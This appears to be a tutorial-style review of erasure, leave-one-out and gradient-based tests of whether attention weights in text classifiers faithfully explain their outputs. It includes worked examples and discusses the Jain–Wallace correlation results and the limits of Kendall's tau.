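# Erasure and Ablation Tests of Whether Highly Weighted Tokens Cause a Classifier's Output

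## The claim under test and the parts of an erasure test

A text classifier assigns a piece of writing to one of a fixed set of classes, such as positive or negative for a film review, or one of ten topics for a question on a web forum. Many classifiers contain an attention layer, which gives each part of the text a number called its attention weight. The weights are never negative and sum to 1, so they look like shares of responsibility, and people often interpret the largest ones as the reason for the decision. In an erasure test of this interpretation, an experimenter removes the highly weighted parts of a text, runs the trained classifier again and checks whether the output changes.

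Jain and Wallace (2019) give a typical case in *Attention is not Explanation*. A reviewer describes wondering, fifteen minutes into a film, whether to leave the theater, and ends by calling it a waste of time. The classifier outputs 0.01 on a scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). The word "waste" stands out in the heatmap, which shades each word by its attention weight. A reader naturally concludes that "waste" caused the negative output, and this causal claim needs testing.

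This reading of attention weights has a respectable history. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, introduced attention to machine translation so that the model need not pack a whole source sentence into one fixed-length vector. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2016), in *Hierarchical Attention Networks for Document Classification*, built a classifier that weights the words within each sentence and then the sentences within the document. They wrote that attention gives "insight into which words and sentences contribute to the classification decision". They supported this with heatmaps and by showing that, in restaurant reviews, the weight on "good" tends to rise with the star rating while the weight on "bad" tends to fall. That is decent evidence that the weights respond to context, but they obtained it without removing any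 words. The practice has continued beyond these small models. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, call the analysis of attention weights a standard approach to interpreting large language models.

### From tokens to a decision

Most of the debate about attention as explanation concerns a model small enough to write out in full. In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) describe the typical model as a recurrent text classifier with a single attention layer, unlike the transformers behind current language models, which have many.

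The program splits the text into $T$ tokens, which here are words. An embedding table maps each token to a vector, a list of numbers that training adjusts. The encoder then maps the sequence of embeddings to a new sequence of vectors $h_1, \dots, h_T$, one for each position. It usually makes one pass through the text from left to right and another from right to left, and $h_t$ joins the results of both passes at position $t$. The vector at the position of "waste" can therefore carry information from anywhere in the review. These vectors are the attended items, which the attention layer averages. In the upper layer of the network that Yang and colleagues built, each attended item represents a sentence.

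The attention layer scores every item and converts the scores into weights with a function called the softmax:

$$u_t = \tanh(W h_t + b), \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{\exp(u_t^\top c)}{\sum_{k=1}^{T} \exp(u_k^\top c)}$$

Training sets the matrix $W$ and the vectors $b$ and $c$. The exponential makes every weight positive, and the division makes them sum to 1. The exponential also magnifies differences, so scores of 3, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. A fairly modest gap in scores can therefore produce one dark word in a heatmap.

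The layer then forms the weighted sum

$$v = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t h_t$$

and a linear output layer turns $v$ into a probability for each class. With only two classes a single number is enough, $\hat{y} = \sigma(\theta \cdot v)$, where training sets the vector $\theta$ and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

Substituting the weighted sum into the output layer gives

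$$\theta \cdot v = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t s_t, \qquad s_t = \theta \cdot h_t$$

so each item contributes its weight *times* $s_t$, the evidence that its vector holds for the positive class (or against it, if $s_t$ is negative). The heatmap shows $\alpha_t$ and leaves out $s_t$. An item with a large weight and an $s_t$ near zero adds almost nothing. Cunningham and Muça Cirone make a related point about language models, where an item's contribution to the output of an attention layer depends on its weight, on the length of its vector and on how far that vector points the same way as the output. In the heads they plot from the model Llama 3.1 8B, the first token of the text takes a large share of the weight and contributes very little.

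### Three claims in one heatmap

Someone who looks at the heatmap and blames "waste" has usually accepted three things at once:

- The attention weight on "waste" is high.
- The output would change without "waste".
- A person who sees "waste" highlighted finds it a convincing reason.

Anyone can verify the high weight by printing it. It does not settle whether the output would change, and the algebra above shows why. Suppose an experimenter sets the weight of item $i$ to zero and scales up the other weights so that they again sum to 1. The number inside $\sigma$ then moves by

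$$\alpha_i \,(s_i - \bar{s}_{-i})$$

where $\bar{s}_{-i}$ is the weighted average of the evidence in the remaining items. A large weight produces a large change only if the item differs from the rest. Take three items with weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and evidence −2, −2 and +1 (invented numbers). The output is 0.15, which is negative. Without the item that holds 60 percent of the weight it rises to 0.22, still negative, because the next item carries the same evidence. In terms of the number inside $\sigma$, that removal causes a shift of 0.45. Removing the item with a weight of only 0.1 causes a shift of 0.30.

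Attention weights that people find convincing can also fail to identify the words that most affect the output. Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019), in *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, trained a classifier to judge how one party in a sentence feels about another, and also trained its attention weights to match the cue words that human annotators had marked. On the MPQA collection of sentences, crowd workers called the resulting heatmaps sensible 93.3 percent of the time, against 87.9 percent for ordinary attention. The researchers then looked for the word that most lowered the model's confidence when replaced with an "unknown word" token. A person going down the attention ranking would need about 17 words to reach it, and the words ranked above it held 0.69 of the total weight, compared with about 0.5 for a random ordering.

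So the heatmaps that people liked were worse than chance at locating the word that mattered most. On a second collection, where annotators had marked very short cues, the same training cut the search for that word from more than eight words to about two for correct predictions. A heatmap can therefore both appeal to people and locate the most influential word, but this has to be checked. The most influential word is itself identified by erasing words one at a time, so the comparison shares any flaws of that method.

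### Faithfulness and the true label

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two properties of an explanation, usually called faithfulness and plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects what the model used to reach its output, and plausibility is how convincing it is to people. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) keeps both and adds utility, which is whether the explanation helps a person do something, such as decide when to rely on the model.

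Jacovi and Goldberg think it is dangerous to confuse a persuasive explanation with one that is accurate about the model. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive but inaccurate explanation of how the model reached it. An explanation can also be useful without being accurate. They imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with it, though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works.

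A test of faithfulness doesn't use the true label, because it concerns why the model produced its output, not whether the output was correct. Suppose a reviewer writes "don't waste another minute, go and see it", and a classifier outputs "negative" because of "waste". The output is wrong, but a heatmap that highlights "waste" explains the error faithfully, and someone trying to repair the classifier needs that explanation. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, adopt this rule for their experiments, so a wrong output with a faithful explanation still counts as interpretable. Jacovi and Goldberg add that a test that depends on human labels brings in human expectations about what the model *should* do, and so moves back towards measuring plausibility.

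Not everyone accepts this order of priorities. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, hold that whether attention counts as explanation depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one, and that attention weights offer *an* explanation, not *the* explanation. *Learning to Explain* (2026) goes further and prefers agreement with human rationales as the standard for high-stakes uses. It argues that removal tests create unnatural inputs, that other pathways in the model can compensate for a missing feature, and that no ground truth exists to validate the result. All three objections have force and are reasons to trust erasure less, but they don't make agreement with annotators evidence about the model.

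Jacovi and Goldberg expect every explanation method to fail on some inputs, because an explanation simplifies what it explains. They therefore ask for faithfulness to be judged by degree rather than as a yes or no. One review in which deleting "waste" changes nothing is therefore weak evidence against attention weights in general. It is more informative to know how often this happens and on which models.

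### The five choices

Erasure is a form of ablation, the practice of disabling part of an input or a model to see what changes. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) traces the logic to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares a case where a factor is present with a case where it is absent. The paper shows that 26 explanation methods differ in only three respects: how they remove a feature, what model behavior they examine, and how they summarize each feature's influence. Those methods produce importance scores, whereas an erasure test checks scores that already exist, such as attention weights. Designing such a test involves five choices, which vary considerably across published tests.

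| Choice | Zhong and colleagues | Serrano and Smith | Cunningham and Muça Cirone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking under test | Attention weights | Attention weights | Attention weights and three measures that add information about the vectors |
| Place of erasure | Input word | Final attention layer | Every attention layer |
| Replacement | "Unknown word" token | Weight of zero, other weights rescaled | Zero vector |
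| Measurement | Model's confidence in its prediction | Divergence; decision flips | Quality of next-token prediction; task accuracy |
| Comparison | Random ordering | Random item; three rival rankings | The four measures with one another |

Serrano and Smith take a heatmap to imply an importance ranking, in which an item $i$ with more weight than item $j$ should matter more to the output. This reading is charitable because it doesn't require the sizes of the weights to be meaningful, but it also treats 0.31 against 0.30 the same as 0.90 against 0.05. In a language model, each token receives many weights, so ranking tokens also requires deciding how to combine them. Cunningham and Muça Cirone average the weights that a token receives from its own position and all later ones, separately for each attention head.

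**Where to erase.** If the experimenter deletes "waste" from the input, the encoder runs on a different text, and every other vector may change along with the attention weights. Erasing at the attention layer leaves the other vectors unchanged. Serrano and Smith erase there to separate the attention layer's effects from the encoder's, and they describe this as the lowest standard that attention might be expected to meet. Failing the test therefore counts against the claim that highly weighted tokens cause the output, but passing it would not establish that claim for the word "waste", because the erased vector may hold information from neighboring words.

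An erasure test can delete a token or replace it with a mask token, a zero vector or a different word. Bastings and Filippova distinguish setting a word's embedding to zero from leaving the word out of the text. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that substitutes plausible alternatives. When Serrano and Smith set a weight to zero, they rescale the others, since otherwise the weighted sum would shrink towards zero as it never did in training. The concern with all these rules is that the output may change because the altered input is unusual rather than because something important was removed.

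**What to measure.** The simplest measurement is the fall in the probability of a class. *Behind the [MASK]* (2026), which concerns a classifier that detects dementia from text, masks the tokens with the highest importance scores and subtracts the new probability of dementia from the original one. Other tests compare the whole output before and after, $p$ and $q$. Jain and Wallace use the total variation distance,

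$$\mathrm{TVD}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k |p_k - q_k|$$

and Serrano and Smith use the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k p_k \log\frac{p_k}{m_k} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k q_k \log\frac{q_k}{m_k}, \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)$$

which is 0 for identical outputs and at most about 0.69. Serrano and Smith also count decision flips, cases where the most probable class changes. A flip is easy to understand but coarse. In a two-class model a fall from 0.99 to 0.51 is no flip, and a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 is one. The invented example above, with its move from 0.15 to 0.22, has a total variation distance of 0.07 and no flip.

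An erasure test needs a control, because deleting any five words from a short review is likely to change the classifier's probability. The minimal control is to remove a random item from the same text. A stricter one is to remove items in the order given by another ranking. If that changes the decision after fewer removals, the attention weights did not put the most important items first. Serrano and Smith use both controls and conclude that attention weights are a noisy guide to importance. Cunningham and Muça Cirone compare four measures on language models and find that raw attention weights do worst. Their main comparison leaves out certain tokens, typically at the start of a text, that receive heavy weight but carry little meaning, because deleting them does disproportionate damage to the model and would make the result harder to interpret.

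The ideal comparison would be with the smallest set of items whose removal flips the decision. Finding that set with certainty can require trying every subset, which means about a thousand subsets for a document of ten sentences and more than $10^{30}$ for a text of a hundred words. Serrano and Smith therefore compare against rival rankings instead, which can show that an ordering is poor but not that it is good.

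## Removing words from the input one at a time

Deletion alone can produce a ranking to set against the attention weights. An experimenter runs the classifier on the whole text and notes the class with the highest probability. She deletes the first word, runs the classifier on what remains, and notes the new probability of that same class. The fall from the old probability to the new one is the word's leave-one-out score. She then puts the word back, deletes the second word instead, and carries on to the end of the text. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, define the score of word $i$ in this way. In symbols,

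$$\mathrm{LOO}_i = P_c(\text{full text}) - P_c(\text{text without word } i)$$

where $c$ is the class that the model predicts for the full text and $P_c$ is the probability that it gives to that class.

Suppose a classifier gives a film review a probability of 0.97 of being negative (all the numbers here are invented). The probability is 0.60 without "waste", 0.96 without "theater" and 0.99 without "charming". Each word's score is the drop in probability when it is removed, so the scores are 0.37, 0.01 and −0.02. The negative score means that "charming" made the review seem less negative to the classifier. An attention weight can't show this because it can't be below zero. The scores also don't have to sum to 1 or any other fixed total. Because the word is deleted from the input, its score measures the effect of the word itself, not of the vector at its position. Zhong and colleagues used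 this method to find the word whose removal most lowered their model's confidence, but put an "unknown word" token in its place.

A text of $n$ words requires $n$ runs in addition to the first run on the full text. This is practical for a small classifier and a 120-word review, but a language model's prompt may have many thousands of tokens. *AttriBoT* (2024) reduces the computation by reusing calculations that a deletion leaves unchanged, by running a smaller model in place of the large one, and by removing large blocks of text before testing smaller pieces of the blocks that matter.

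Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, show that the number of runs need not grow with the length of the text. They give every token a suppression level from 0 (kept) to 1 (fully suppressed), so that the output becomes a smooth function of these levels. A series expansion around the full prompt then approximates the effect of fully suppressing one token. The gradient gives the first-order term for every token at once, and measurements in random directions estimate the higher-order terms. They then measure the tokens with the least certain estimates exactly, using one run for each. Getting every estimate to within an error of order $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}/\varepsilon$ runs. This guarantee depends on the higher-order terms shrinking fast enough. They found decay consistent with this in the small model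 Llama 3.2 1B, but warn that some ways of implementing the suppression would not have this property.

### Word scores in three sentiment models

Both of these papers credit leave-one-out to Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*. Kádár, Chrupała and Alishahi (2016) had deleted single words earlier that year, in *Representation of linguistic form and function in recurrent neural networks*. They computed an "omission score" by comparing the network's final hidden vector for a sentence such as "the black dog is running" with its vector for "the dog is running". The score is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It can be large even when the vector moves only in directions that the output layer ignores, whereas Li and colleagues measured the output itself.

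They started from the model's loss on a text $e$ with correct label $c$, which is $S(e,c) = -\log P(c \mid e)$. The loss is zero when the model is certain of the correct label and grows as that label's probability falls. The importance of a word $w$ is the relative change in the loss after its deletion, averaged over the set $E$ of test texts that contain it:

$$I(w) = \frac{1}{|E|} \sum_{e \in E} \frac{S(e,c,\neg w) - S(e,c)}{S(e,c)}$$

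Here $S(e,c,\neg w)$ is the loss without the word. (Li and colleagues print the two terms of the numerator the other way round, but their published scores, which are positive for harmful deletions, follow the order above.)

They applied the score to three classifiers trained on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which contains 11,855 sentences from film reviews, labeled on a five-grade scale from very negative to very positive. The simplest classifier was a plain recurrent network (RNN). The others were an LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what it retains from one word to the next, and a Bi-LSTM, which processes the sentence in both directions. Their accuracies on whole sentences were 45.3, 50.1 and 52.6 percent, respectively.

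| Word | RNN | LSTM | Bi-LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| greatest | 0.74 | 5.59 | 9.46 |
| worst | 0.97 | 4.70 | 7.74 |
| hated | 4.34 | 3.51 | 6.56 |
| waste | 2.34 | 3.60 | 4.58 |
| disaster | 0.02 | 3.36 | 3.73 |
| love | 1.00 | 1.79 | 1.68 |

The Bi-LSTM is usually the most sensitive to the loss of a sentiment word, and Li and colleagues suggest that the gates help a network focus on such words. The formula may also explain the result, because it divides by the original loss and so magnifies changes in confident predictions. A fall from 0.99 to 0.90 in the probability of the correct label gives a score of 9.5, while an equal fall from 0.50 to 0.41 gives 0.29. A more confident model will therefore tend to produce bigger scores. The plain difference in probability that Feng and colleagues use doesn't have this problem.

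Some scores were negative, meaning the model did better without the word. "Shame" scored −0.84 in a positive sentence about a film that "evokes shame among all who are party to it". Deleting the word removed 84 percent of the loss, which would raise a correct-label probability of 0.10, for example, to 0.69. "Bonehead" scored −0.82 in "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", which is labeled very positive. Li and colleagues sort such cases into kinds of error. Sometimes a sentiment word describes the plot rather than the film, or the context reverses its usual meaning. In other cases it describes something that isn't so ("i should be enjoying this"), or it belongs to a concession, as "revelatory" does in a sentence that begins by calling the film flat.

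These scores use the correct label, whereas Feng and colleagues use the label that the model predicts. The two are the same when the model is right. When a two-class model is wrong, a word that raises the probability of the wrong class lowers that of the correct class by the same amount, so the two versions of the score have opposite signs. A word like "shame" would then be at the bottom of one ranking and at the top of the other. Explaining why the model produced its output requires the predicted label, because faithfulness depends on how the model reached its prediction, whether or not the prediction is correct. The correct label suits Li and colleagues' purpose here, which was to find the words that lead a model into mistakes.

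### What one deletion measures

A leave-one-out score measures the effect of removing a word while all the other words stay. *Double Trouble* (2021) gives the example "Enormously entertaining for moviegoers of any age," which the classifier labels "positive" with a confidence of 1.0. The label and confidence stay the same when any one of the seven words is deleted, so all seven scores are zero to the precision reported. Something in the sentence led to the output, but the zeros show only that each word was unnecessary when the other six were present, as happens when several words support the same label.

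A little algebra shows where the dependence on company comes from. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be 1 if a word is present and 0 if it is absent, and let the model's score for a class, before its conversion into a probability, be

$$z = \beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2 + \gamma x_1 x_2$$

With both words present, deleting the first lowers $z$ by $\beta_1 + \gamma$, deleting the second lowers it by $\beta_2 + \gamma$, and deleting both lowers it by $\beta_1 + \beta_2 + \gamma$. Adding the two single-deletion scores therefore counts the joint effect $\gamma$ twice. If the words matter only as a phrase, with $\beta_1 = \beta_2 = 0$ and $\gamma = 2$, each word gets a score of 2, although deleting both lowers $z$ by only 2. With $\beta_1 = \beta_2 = 2$ and $\gamma = -2$, each word gets a score of zero, although deleting both lowers $z$ by 2. A word's effect on $z$ is independent of its neighbors only when $\gamma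 = 0$, as in a linear model.

Feng and colleagues found this dependence in a model that answers questions about a paragraph. They gave it the question "What company won free advertisement due to QuickBooks contest?" and repeatedly removed the least important word, recomputing the leave-one-out scores at each step. The word "advertisement" had the highest score of the remaining words at the second step and the lowest at the third, after the removal of just one more word that was scored as unimportant. A heatmap of leave-one-out scores is therefore accurate only for the exact text it was computed on, and it can be quite wrong for a text one word shorter. Any test that removes several words in the order of their scores is affected, because the scores are out of date after the first removal.

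A score that looks wrong to a person may still describe the model accurately. In another example from Feng and colleagues, the question is "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", and the paragraph gives the practice grounds of both the Broncos and the Panthers. With "Broncos" removed, nobody could tell which team the question is about, but the model gives the same correct answer with about the same confidence, roughly 0.9. They argue that the fault is in the model, not in leave-one-out, which exposes it by giving the word a low score. Large scores are less reliable, because an incomplete sentence may itself change the model's output.

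### The fewest words whose removal changes the decision

Single deletions often leave the decision where it was, so Li and colleagues also looked for the smallest group of words whose joint removal changes it. If $L_e$ is the label that the model gives to text $e$, and $D$ is a set of words from that text, the problem is

$$\min_D |D| \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_{e-D} \neq L_e$$

This time the label is the model's own, whether or not it is correct.

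The obvious method is to remove each word on its own, then each pair, then each group of three, and so on until the label changes. A review of 120 words has 7,140 pairs and 280,840 groups of three, which is still manageable, but it has about 190 million groups of five and $1.2 \times 10^{14}$ groups of ten. At a thousand runs per second, testing the groups of five would take a little over two days, and testing the groups of ten would take more than 3,600 years.

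A better algorithm is unlikely to remove the difficulty entirely. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) prove that finding the fewest input changes that flip a neural network's output is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in time polynomial in the input's length. Their proof also applies to deleting words. For example, a network might output "negative" as long as both words of at least one pair on a certain list remain. Flipping the output then requires deleting at least one word from every pair, and doing so with the fewest deletions is vertex cover, a classic NP-hard graph problem. This result concerns the worst case, however, and the problem is easy for a review in which a single word decides the output.

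Linear classifiers are easy too, because each word adds a fixed amount to the score. Deleting words from the largest contribution downwards therefore changes the class with the fewest deletions. In *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, Martens and Provost (2014) prove that their search procedure, published before Li and colleagues took up the problem, finds this smallest set for linear classifiers. The procedure tries every single deletion, takes the one that moves the score furthest towards a change of class, tries adding each remaining word to it, and continues from the most promising group so far. It may miss the smallest set for nonlinear models.

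The search was tested on classifiers that flag web pages with adult content, with at most 30 words deleted per page. With a linear classifier, it found a set of words whose removal changed the classification for 84 percent of the pages, and the smallest set averaged 15.1 words. With a nonlinear classifier, it found such a set for 82 percent of the pages, and the smallest averaged 11.1 words. The search also found an average of 12 equally small sets per page for the linear classifier and 18 for the nonlinear one. So even a perfect search may not identify a unique set of words behind a decision, because removing any one of several equally small sets can change it.

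"Smallest" can also mean two things, which *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) distinguishes. A set of words that has the required effect is cardinally minimal if no set with fewer words has that effect, and subset-minimal if no smaller part of it does. Suppose deleting "awful" flips a decision, and so does deleting "dull" and "slow" together, but deleting either of those two alone does not. The pair is then subset-minimal but not cardinally minimal, because deleting "awful" alone is enough.

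Li and colleagues approached the search with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward. They trained a second model, called a policy, to go through the text and decide at each word whether to remove it ($z_t = 1$) or keep it ($z_t = 0$), using the vector that the classifier computes at that position. The classifier, which stays fixed throughout, then labels the remaining words. The policy receives the reward

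$$R = \frac{1}{|D|}\,\mathbf{1}(L_{e-D} \neq L_e) \;-\; \gamma \sum_{s} \sum_{t \in s} |z_t - z_{t-1}|$$

where $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ is 1 if the label changes and 0 if it doesn't, and $s$ runs over the sentences. Before the penalty, a flip with two removed words earns 0.5 and a flip with ten earns 0.1. The penalty, whose strength is $\gamma$, grows each time the policy switches between keeping and removing within a sentence. It favors whole phrases, which are easier to read, but it also means that the policy may prefer three adjacent words to two scattered ones. Training makes choices more likely when they earn more than a baseline estimate of the reward.

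The texts were hotel reviews from TripAdvisor, averaging about 120 words, with separate ratings from 1 to 5 for value, rooms, service and location. Li and colleagues compared a Bi-LSTM with a memory network, which has attention over both words and sentences. In the printed sample reviews, the policy for the memory network removes phrases about the aspect being rated, while the policy for the Bi-LSTM removes more words and sometimes deletes passages about other aspects of the hotel. They take this as a sign that the memory network is the better model, and it was also more accurate on all four aspects (39.4 against 29.8 percent for rooms, for example).

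The evidence for that conclusion is thin. It consists of a handful of reviews, with no average number of removed words and no comparison with exhaustive search on short texts. The policy also works from the classifier's own vectors, so poor vectors could lead to a poor search. A single run of the classifier can verify that removing a given set of words flips the decision, but not that no smaller set would. If removing words in order of attention weight takes twelve deletions to flip the decision and a search finds a set of three, the attention ranking is a poor guide to that decision. If the search also needs twelve, the ranking may be excellent, or both methods may have missed a smaller set.

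## Gradient scores, and whether attention agrees with them and with leave-one-out

Leave-one-out needs a separate run of the classifier for every word. A gradient score uses the slope of the output at the original text to estimate the effect of removing a word. One forward and one backward pass give the scores for all the words.

Let $x_i$ now stand for the embedding of word $i$, and let $P_c$ be the probability of the predicted class. The gradient $\nabla_{x_i} P_c$ is a list of slopes, one for each number in the embedding, and each slope is the rate at which $P_c$ changes as that number changes. If the embedding moves from $x_i$ to $x_i'$ and the other words stay as they are, the first-order Taylor approximation is

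$$P_c(x_i') \approx P_c(x_i) + \nabla_{x_i} P_c \cdot (x_i' - x_i)$$

Erasing the word with a zero vector means setting $x_i' = 0$, so the predicted fall in probability is

$$P_c(x_i) - P_c(0) \approx \nabla_{x_i} P_c \cdot x_i$$

The dot on the right multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. For example, if the embedding is (2, −1) and the gradient is (0.1, −0.05), the score is 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.25, so the predicted drop in probability without the word is 0.25.

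Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes slopes during training, works backwards from the output and computes the slopes for every embedding in a single pass. Feng and colleagues used the dot product in all their word-removal experiments because it selected the same words as an exhaustive search. Strictly, the dot product approximates the effect of replacing a word with a zero vector, which differs from deletion in a recurrent network because the word's position stays in the text, empty.

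### Where the slope misleads

The approximation assumes that the slope stays constant all the way from the embedding to zero. Suppose that one word decides the output:

$$P_c = \sigma(8a - 3)$$

Here $a$ is 1 when the word is present and 0 when it is absent, and values in between shrink its embedding. The probability is $\sigma(5) = 0.993$ with the word and $\sigma(-3) = 0.047$ without it, so the leave-one-out score is 0.95. The sigmoid is almost flat at $a = 1$, where its slope is only 0.053, so the gradient score is about an eighteenth of the effect of removing the word. This is called saturation, and it is worst when the classifier is most confident.

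The log-odds, the number inside the sigmoid, has no flat region. Its slope in the example is 8, and deletion lowers it by exactly that amount. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), which concerns tracing a language model's output to its training data, derives a similar result. The gradient of the usual training loss with respect to the model's final scores equals the gradient of the negative log-odds multiplied by $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct token. The loss gradient therefore vanishes as the model becomes certain, while the log-odds gradient does not.

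When the output sigmoid of a two-class model saturates, it shrinks every word's gradient score by the same factor, so the importance ranking doesn't change. Saturation inside the encoder can change the ranking, because the functions there can be flat for one word and steep for another.

Bastings and Filippova describe a remedy called integrated gradients, which averages the gradient at $m$ points between a baseline $b$, such as all zero vectors, and the real embeddings:

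$$\mathrm{IG}_i = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_{x_i} P_c\!\left(b + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - b)\right)\cdot (x_i - b_i)$$

Five steps raise the score in the example from 0.05 to 0.91. But the method moves all the words away from the baseline together, so in a text of several words it no longer estimates the effect of removing one word from the full text.

Saturation is one case of a general limit on gradient scores. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) proves that wherever the output curves, the error of an estimate from the gradient alone grows with the square of the size of the change. Removing a word is a large change because it moves the input by the full length of the word's embedding. Liaw and colleagues add higher-order terms to their leave-one-out estimates for the same reason.

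Gradient scores also differ in whether they keep the sign. Like a leave-one-out score, the dot product is negative for a word that counts against the predicted class. Its absolute value discards the sign, so "charming" can rank beside "waste" in a negative review. A third version uses the length of the gradient vector and ignores the embedding. In Bastings and Filippova's terms, this length measures sensitivity and the dot product measures saliency. With a gradient of (0.3, 0.4) and an embedding of (4, −3), the length is 0.5 but the dot product is 0. To first order, the word contributes nothing, but a different word in its place might change the output considerably.

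### The correlation experiment

Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights faithfully explain a prediction, they should correlate with other measures of a word's importance. To test this, they trained bidirectional LSTM classifiers with a single attention layer and compared the attention weight of every word in every test text with the word's gradient score and leave-one-out score.

Their gradient score for a word starts from its one-hot vector, a list as long as the vocabulary with a 1 for that word and 0 everywhere else. The score is the absolute value of the derivative of the output with respect to the entry that holds the 1. Multiplying the one-hot vector by the embedding table gives the word's embedding, so by the chain rule the derivative is the dot product of the embedding and the gradient of the output with respect to it. Their leave-one-out score is the total variation distance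 between the outputs with and without the word. Both scores suit a comparison with attention weights because, like the weights, they are never negative.

The gradient omits one route from a word to the output. Changing an embedding changes the attended items $h_t$ and also the weights $\alpha_t$, so the weighted sum $v$ responds in two ways:

$$\frac{\partial v}{\partial x_i} = \sum_t \alpha_t \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_i} + \sum_t h_t \frac{\partial \alpha_t}{\partial x_i}$$

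Jain and Wallace keep the first sum and drop the second because they wanted to measure how the output depends on a word when its attention is held at the value shown in the heatmap. This could leave out a real part of the word's influence. Leave-one-out avoids that problem by rerunning the whole model, including the attention layer, and it gave comparable results.

They measured agreement with Kendall's tau. For a text of $n$ words, take all $n(n-1)/2$ pairs of words, and let $C$ be the number of pairs that the two rankings put in the same order and $D$ the number that they put in opposite orders. Without ties,

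$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0. The share of pairs in the same order is $(1+\tau)/2$.

The table gives the average tau for the seven classification tasks, with a separate figure for each of the two classes.

| Task | Average length in words | Attention and gradients | Attention and leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
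| Film-review sentences (SST) | 19 | 0.40, 0.38 | 0.34, 0.33 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 179 | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.30, 0.31 |
| Tweets about drug reactions | 20 | 0.45, 0.45 | 0.29, 0.40 |
| Baseball or hockey (20 Newsgroups) | 115 | 0.08, 0.13 | 0.05, 0.14 |
| World or business news (AG News) | 36 | 0.42, 0.35 | 0.35, 0.32 |
| Hospital summaries, diabetes | 1,858 | 0.47, 0.38 | 0.44, 0.38 |
| Hospital summaries, type of anemia | 2,188 | 0.42, 0.43 | 0.42, 0.44 |

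A tau of 0.37 on IMDB means that attention and gradients rank about 69 percent of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50 percent for unrelated rankings. On 20 Newsgroups the share is 54 to 57 percent. For the review that ends by calling the film a waste of time, tau is 0.29. The correlation is statistically significant for nearly every IMDB review because the reviews are long, and in a long text even a weak correlation is unlikely to arise by chance. Average tau was 0.11 to 0.31 on four question-answering tasks and 0.36 to 0.44 on a task about whether one sentence follows from another.

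Gradients and leave-one-out agreed with each other much better than either did with attention. Their tau was on average more than 0.2 higher than the tau between attention and leave-one-out, with the sentence-pair task as the only exception, and about 0.25 higher than the tau between attention and gradients. Jain and Wallace concluded that attention weights do not agree strongly or consistently with standard measures of importance, and that this should worry anyone who treats the weights as explanations.

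### Does a low tau count against attention?

The conclusion follows only if gradients and leave-one-out rank the words roughly correctly, and Jain and Wallace say that neither is ground truth. Both can fail on the same text. For "Enormously entertaining for moviegoers of any age", all seven leave-one-out scores were zero, and the gradients may be near zero too. Any ranking of the words by such scores is arbitrary, so a low correlation with it is not evidence for or against attention.

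The close agreement between gradient scores and leave-one-out is also weaker support than it looks. The gradient score approximates the effect of erasing a word, so the two should agree whenever the approximation is decent, even if erasure is a poor measure of importance. They therefore aren't two independent pieces of evidence against attention.

Another problem with Kendall's tau is that it gives every pair of words the same influence. *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder, 2022) illustrates this with the sentence "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great." One invented method gives "great" a score of 1.00 and the other six words scores that rise from 0.01 to 0.06. Another gives "great" 0.80 and the other words the same scores in reverse order. The two heatmaps would look the same to any reader, but the methods agree only on the 6 pairs that include "great" and disagree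 on the other 15, so tau is −0.43.

In longer texts, tau depends almost entirely on how the rankings order the unimportant words. A review of 179 words has 15,931 pairs. If two rankings agree perfectly on the top five words and order the remaining 174 at random, the expected tau is only about 0.06. Two rankings that put the top five in opposite orders but agree on everything else have a tau of 0.999. The 0.37 on IMDB is therefore compatible with excellent or terrible agreement on the few words a person notices in a heatmap.

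Jain and Wallace acknowledge that irrelevant words may add noise to tau. They reply first that such noise should also lower the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out, which stays high. Second, it should lower the agreement in models with a simpler encoder, where attention correlates far better with both measures. The first reply assumes that the noise affects all the comparisons equally, which is doubtful. Gradients and leave-one-out may well give unimportant words similar tiny scores, and so rank even those words similarly, because one measure approximates the other. There is no comparable reason to expect attention weights to rank those words the same way.

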